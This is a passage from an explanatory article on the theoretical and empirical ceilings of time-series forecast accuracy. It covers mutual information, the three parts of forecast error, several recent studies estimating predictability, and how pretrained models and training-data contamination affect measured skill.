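Mutual information can be high even when R-squared is zero. Suppose a share moves by exactly 1% on calm days and 2% on turbulent ones, with both kinds of day equally common and rises and falls equally likely. Knowing today whether tomorrow will be calm or turbulent provides 0.69 nats of information, because it rules out two of the four possible outcomes, but the best forecast of the return is still zero. The ceiling for logarithmic scoring therefore does not translate directly into a ceiling for squared error. But if the outcomes themselves are normally distributed,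 no forecast can have a relative error below e raised to minus the mutual information, however complicated the dependence.

The ceiling also depends on the baseline. DelSole and Tippett include the annual and daily cycles in the baseline, so a forecast gets no credit for predicting that summer will be warmer than winter. The next table shows the ceiling with and without these cycles in the baseline for the earlier example of regional electricity demand, assuming all parts of demand are normally distributed.

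| Days ahead | Information beyond the overall distribution of demand | Information beyond the distribution for that hour and date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 nats | 0.64 nats |
| 7 | 1.46 nats | 0.21 nats |
| 30 | 1.25 nats | 0 |

The calendar contributes the same 1.25 nats in every row, which accounts for the difference. The decline with the horizon comes entirely from the weather and the short-lived remainder. A random walk has no long-run distribution, so for exchange rates and share prices the ceiling has to be defined for changes rather than levels.

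### Why processing data adds no information

Nothing that a forecaster calculates from the available data can contain more information about the outcome than the data themselves. This is a basic theorem called the data processing inequality. A calculation can also lose useful information. For example, averaging demand over each day removes the time of the evening peak.

A neural network is also a function of its inputs, so a larger network can get closer to the limit by using those inputs better, but it cannot raise the limit. Raising it takes new data that contain information about the outcome missing from the existing data, or more accurate readings from existing instruments. DelSole and Tippett give the example of hurricanes. Before satellites, many went unobserved over the ocean, so forecasters could not predict well where they would reach land. Weather data similarly raise the limit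 for demand forecasts.

The theorem applies to flawed forecasts too. *Predictability and Information Theory. Part II*, a companion to DelSole's 2004 paper, shows that the predictability of the real system and the predictability of the forecasting model both limit how much information a forecast contains about the real outcome. Even if a climate model can predict its own simulated weather three weeks ahead, the real weather may still not be predictable that far ahead.

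Using more of the past also widens the information set. For example, if the forecaster uses only the latest value of Catt's monthly series with yearly seasonality, predictability almost disappears six months ahead and returns at twelve. The table converts that series' correlations to nats.

| Months ahead | Latest value only | Full past |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
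| 13 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

When the full past of a stationary series is known, the highest achievable forecast skill never increases with the horizon, because all the data available for an early forecast of a value are also available for a forecast made closer to its date.

The difference between the two columns is how much information the older data add. For this series, they add 0.51 nats at one month and nothing at 12 months, where the latest value comes from the same month of the previous year and already contains all the useful information. Catt describes the opposite pattern, with a negligible difference at short horizons and a large one at seasonal horizons.

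In machine-learning benchmarks, the small linear model SparseTSF forecast electricity use much better from 720 past hours than from 96, and much of that improvement probably came from the additional information in the longer history.

### The three parts of forecast error

Real forecasts are less accurate than the limit allows for two reasons. The model may have the wrong form, or it may have the right form but coefficients that cannot be estimated accurately from a short or changing record. The expected squared error is therefore the sum of an irreducible part, the error from the model's form and the error from estimating its coefficients.

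Suppose a factory's weekly electricity use has a variance of 100. New orders account for 30 of this, outdoor temperature for 20, and nothing in the information set explains the other 50, so the highest achievable R-squared is 0.50. The table shows the expected results of three regressions fitted to either 40 or 400 weeks of data, assuming all the variables are normally distributed and unrelated to each other.

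| Inputs | Weeks of data | Irreducible | Imperfect model | Learning | Out-of-sample R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 40 | 50 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.28 |
| Orders and temperature | 40 | 50 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.47 |
| Both, plus 20 irrelevant series | 40 | 50 | 0 | 64.7 | −0.15 |
| Orders | 400 | 50 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Orders and temperature | 400 | 50 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Both, plus 20 irrelevant series | 400 | 50 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.47 |

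With 40 weeks of data, the largest model does worse than the average, although it contains every useful input and a correct set of coefficients exists. Ten times as much data removes nearly all of this problem but does not help the model that leaves out temperature.

More data help less when the process being forecast keeps changing. Suppose that each observation equals a slowly drifting average plus noise of variance σ², and that the average typically moves by 0.1σ per step. A forecaster who averages the last n observations has an extra squared error of about σ²/n from noise and 0.01σ² × n/3 from outdated data. The sum is smallest at about 17 observations, where it is 12% of σ². Adding older records would not reduce it, because they describe an average that no longer applies. Giving recent observations more weight could reduce it only to about 10%. The remaining error disappears only for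 someone who knows the current average, so whether it counts as error from imperfect learning or as irreducible depends on how the limit is defined.

### Learning limits in financial data

The factory's largest model shows that a series can be substantially predictable even when a model's R-squared is negative. In *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) try to infer from such a result the best forecast accuracy any model could achieve.

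Their method applies to any forecast that is a weighted sum of past outcomes, as in a regression. Each past outcome contains noise of variance σ², and the weights carry some of it into the forecast. The variance of that inherited noise is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Calling the average of this sum L, and ignoring any further error from an imperfect model, gives

MSE ≥ σ² × (1 + L)

The weights depend only on the inputs, so a researcher can calculate L exactly and use it to find the largest noise variance consistent with the measured error. In terms of R-squared, the result is

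ceiling ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

For the factory's largest model with 40 weeks of data, L is about 1.29. The formula gives a ceiling of at least 0.50 from the model's R-squared of −0.15, which is correct.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 14 monthly US financial series. They first removed what each series' own previous value could predict. They then turned the latest values of all the series into as many as 20,000 random nonlinear combinations, fitted regressions to data from 1933 to 1989 and tested them on data from 1990 to 2024. The table shows their lower bounds on the ceiling for seven of the series, from two versions of the method, next to their best R-squared from a separate nonlinear model.

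| Series | Lower bound, version 1 | Lower bound, version 2 | Best achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market excess return | 9% | 19% | 2% |
| Dividends / share prices | 24% | 33% | 2% |
| Dividends / earnings | 67% | 41% | 42% |
| Treasury bill rate | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Gap between risky and safe corporate bond yields | 27% | 4% | 14% |
| Gap between long and short interest rates | 0% | 0% | 8% |
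| Inflation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A lower bound of 19% for monthly stock returns is surprisingly high. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, the investor in their example could use such a forecast to earn an average excess return of about 100% a year. Competition among traders should remove a pattern that profitable, unless nobody can find it. Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can, because investors face the same learning limits as researchers. Their ceiling is therefore what somebody who already knew the true relationship could achieve, and about 680 months of training data may be far too few to learn it.

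The figure itself is open to doubt, partly because the method assumes that the noise has the same variance throughout. Suppose instead that returns are completely unpredictable, L is 4, and the variance of returns is 25% higher in the test period than in the training period. With the training variance set to 1, the MSE would be 1.25 + 4 = 5.25. Dividing by 1 + L gives an apparent noise variance of 1.05, compared with a total variance of 1.25, so the formula would imply that at least 16% of the variance is predictable, even though none of it is. Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by dividing each series by its volatility over the previous three years, which worked in their simulations with a standard volatility model. But a modest remaining difference in variance between the periods could produce much of the result. They also report the highest bound from many model sizes, which makes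 the stated 95% confidence too optimistic.

As further support, they report a correlation of 0.80 between the first version's bounds and the best achieved R-squared across the 14 series. The correlation falls to 0.30 without the ratio of dividends to earnings, which has by far the highest bound and the highest R-squared, and which involves no market price.

Chen and colleagues are right that a poor out-of-sample result, particularly from a model with thousands of coefficients, doesn't prove that the ceiling is low. Their numbers for stock returns are much weaker evidence that it is high. (Kelly works for the investment firm AQR, and Malamud advises it.)

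### Estimating a ceiling from data

If a forecast reliably achieves an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.30, the ceiling is at least 0.30. Proving that it is no higher is much harder. A computer's pseudo-random numbers pass ordinary tests for randomness, yet anyone who knows the formula and the starting number can predict every one of them. No test of the data alone can rule out a hidden rule of this kind. Establishing an upper limit requires knowledge from outside the data, such as how trading removes predictable price changes or how small errors grow in the atmosphere.

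Many researchers use entropy measures, which describe how irregular a series is. Spectral entropy, for example, is low when a few regular waves make up most of the series. These measures usually give one number for the whole series, although predictability depends on the horizon. A smooth series can also have low entropy without being predictable. Slow waves dominate a random walk, so its spectral entropy is low, but nobody can forecast its next change.

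Entropy can still help to sort similar series by how predictable they are. Feistel, Domagk and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting*, studied 2,807 weekly records of voltage and current quality from 66 sites on the German transmission grid and forecast them 36 weeks ahead with eight methods. The best method had an average percentage error of 17.6%, compared with 18.8% for repeating the previous year's values. Two measures calculated from the training data alone correlated strongly with the accuracy of all eight methods. One was a form of entropy that is low when a few patterns describe most of the series, and the other was the crest factor, which compares a series' peak with its typical size.

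Feistel and colleagues use these measures to estimate the probability that a forecast will be poor, so that grid staff can check those series by hand. This is sensible, but it doesn't show how much the forecasts could improve. Part of the correlation may also be mechanical, because a series with high peaks relative to its typical size tends to have large percentage errors under any method.

#### The 2026 screening study

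Catt (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Diagnostic Analytics Framework*, directly estimated the mutual information between a series' latest value and its value h steps later, separately for each horizon h. The data came from the M4 forecasting competition, a collection of 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields, of which Catt kept the 42,355 that were long and varied enough. Catt made the estimates using only early data from each series, then measured the errors of three forecasting methods on later data.

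The table shows results for N-BEATS, a neural network. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that, of any two series, the one with more mutual information had the lower error.

| Data | Rank correlation with error | Median error, lowest third by mutual information | Median error, highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | −0.55 | 9.8% | 0.9% |
| Daily | −0.10 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Weekly | −0.70 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
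| Monthly | −0.47 | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Quarterly | −0.62 | 13.1% | 2.7% |
| Yearly | −0.51 | 12.9% | 3.2% |

The estimate is a useful guide to which series are hard to forecast, except in daily data. Catt attributes the weak daily result to the daily errors all being small, which leaves little difference between the series.

Random walks may be another reason. Over a record of T days, values of a random walk that are h days apart have a correlation of about 1 − 3h/T. At a horizon of 14 days, the estimate would be roughly 1.25 nats for a record of 1,000 days and 1.6 nats for one of 2,000. Both series look highly forecastable, the longer one more so, although the changes in both are unpredictable. If many of the daily series behave like this, their ranking by the estimate will partly reflect their length.

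Catt presents the method as a way to rank series and does not claim to estimate a ceiling. Because the method uses only one past value, it would rate the seasonal series discussed above as impossible to forecast six months ahead. Using more past values would help in principle, but it would quickly make the estimates unreliable. In the theoretical paper, Catt considers the approach most practical with at most three past values and at least 200 observations.

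#### The "accuracy law" of 2025

In *Accuracy Law for the Future of Deep Time Series Forecasting*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for a general formula for the lowest error that neural networks and similar models can reach. They trained three models on each of 940 series from many fields to forecast the next 96 steps from the previous 96, and recorded the lowest of the three errors for each series.

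They then compared this error with several measures of predictability. Standard ones did poorly. The correlation with the logarithm of the error was −0.23 for a measure based on spectral entropy, −0.12 for a common test of stationarity and 0.03 for how quickly a series loses its correlation with its own past. Their own measure reached 0.80. It cuts a series into windows of 192 steps, calculates the strength of the waves of each length in every window, and measures how much these strengths vary between windows. With C for this complexity, the fitted curve is

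lowest MSE ≈ e^(0.0054 × C) − 1

A complexity of 50 implies an MSE of 0.31, and one of 100 implies 0.72.

Wang and colleagues treat the curve as a lower bound on the error and call a dataset saturated if most of its series fall below the curve. By this rule, the datasets for exchange rates (all 8 series) and electricity use (314 of 321) are saturated. About 80% of the road traffic series (686 of 862) also fall below the curve, but Wang and colleagues make an exception for this dataset, which they think needs more research.

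The curve describes the errors that three particular models typically achieved on series of a given complexity. It runs through the middle of their results, so about half of the original series must have had lower errors than it predicts. The curve is therefore not a lower bound on error, and a better model would move it down.

The complexity measure also ignores timing. A window with a single price spike has the same wave strengths whether the spike comes in the first hour or the last. The spike's timing may be impossible to predict, but this uncertainty does not raise the measured complexity.

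The claim that forecasts of electricity use have reached their limit is especially doubtful because the tested models were given only 96 past values. SparseTSF improved greatly with 720, which suggests that much of the remaining error came from the short input. The claim is probably right for exchange rates, but better evidence for it is that so many models fail to beat a no-change forecast.

### Pretrained models and the ceiling

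Time-series foundation models are pretrained on millions of other series. Under the three-way split, this should mainly reduce the error that comes from learning on limited data. A model trained on many daily cycles needs only a few days of a new series to detect one. Pretraining doesn't help predict whether next Tuesday will be unusual in a particular town, so the irreducible error should stay the same.

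The results described earlier fit this pattern. On the Texas grid, TimesFM did well only after fine-tuning, which suggests that what it had learned elsewhere was useful but incomplete. For single homes in Erbil, Chronos-2 and exponential smoothing had skills of 25% and 24% one day ahead. If each home's use were a steady level plus independent noise, the highest possible skill would be 29%, so a larger model could not improve much on these results. That limit depends on a simple description of household demand, though, and a forecaster who knew when a family would be away could do better.

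Most tests compare pretrained models only with each other and with simple benchmarks, so they cannot show how much more accurate forecasts could become. Artificial data could show this, because researchers could calculate the exact limit on accuracy for series generated by a known rule and measure how far each model falls below it. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 artificial series to test two pretrained models, and found that both improved when their training gave more weight to complex series.

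#### Language models and news

A language model that reads the news can raise the limit on forecast skill, because the news may contain information that past values do not. How much this helps depends on the series. In the regional electricity demand example, the day-ahead error is 2.4%, mostly from events such as factory shutdowns that neither the calendar nor the weather explains. If half the variance from these events could be predicted from news reports, the lowest possible error would fall to 1.9%, a gain of 0.22 nats.

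Currency traders act on news within minutes, so a published article adds little information beyond the latest price. The 2026 study that used central-bank news to forecast the US-Canadian dollar exchange rate is consistent with this, since none of its models beat a no-change forecast. The study does not show what a language model could do with news not yet reflected in the price.

#### Test data seen in training

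Pretrained models can also appear to do well because their training data included the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that accidentally used three datasets on which TimesFM and two other models had been trained. The paper reports that these models had 47% to 184% lower MSE than the best models not trained on those datasets. MSE cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figures probably mean that the other models' MSE was that much higher, which would make the trained models' MSE 32% to 65% lower. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between the models. In another case, a published study tested foundation models on the widely used electricity dataset, although all of them had been trained on it.

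A less obvious problem is what *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) calls indirect leakage. The training data exclude the test series but include a closely related one, such as a second sensor's record of the same weather on the same days. The model's information set then contains part of the future. In the autoregression with a coefficient of 0.95, a forecast 30 steps ahead can have an R-squared of at most 0.05 without leakage. A model that had memorised a related series with a correlation of 0.9 to the outcome could reach 0.81. A score above the limit is therefore a sign of leaked information.

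The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* describes an earlier experiment in which training a small transformer with and without related series from the same period changed the error by an average of about 12%. That experiment gave no margin of error and did not use a released foundation model. The 2026 study instead adds copies of test series to a model's training data and counts how many are needed to noticeably improve the forecasts. Language models seem to be sensitive to such copies, since Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2026 that a single copy of a test set in the training data lowered the error on it. A language model's training data may also include news reports of the outcomes it is supposed to forecast.

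Only data recorded after a model's release are certain to be new to it. A model can do worse on these data because earlier test data leaked into its training, or because the new period is harder to forecast, as 2022 would have been for electricity prices. Running a seasonal-naive forecast on both periods would help to separate the two explanations. If its error rises by as much as the model's, the harder period is the more likely cause, and if only the model's error rises, leakage becomes more plausible.
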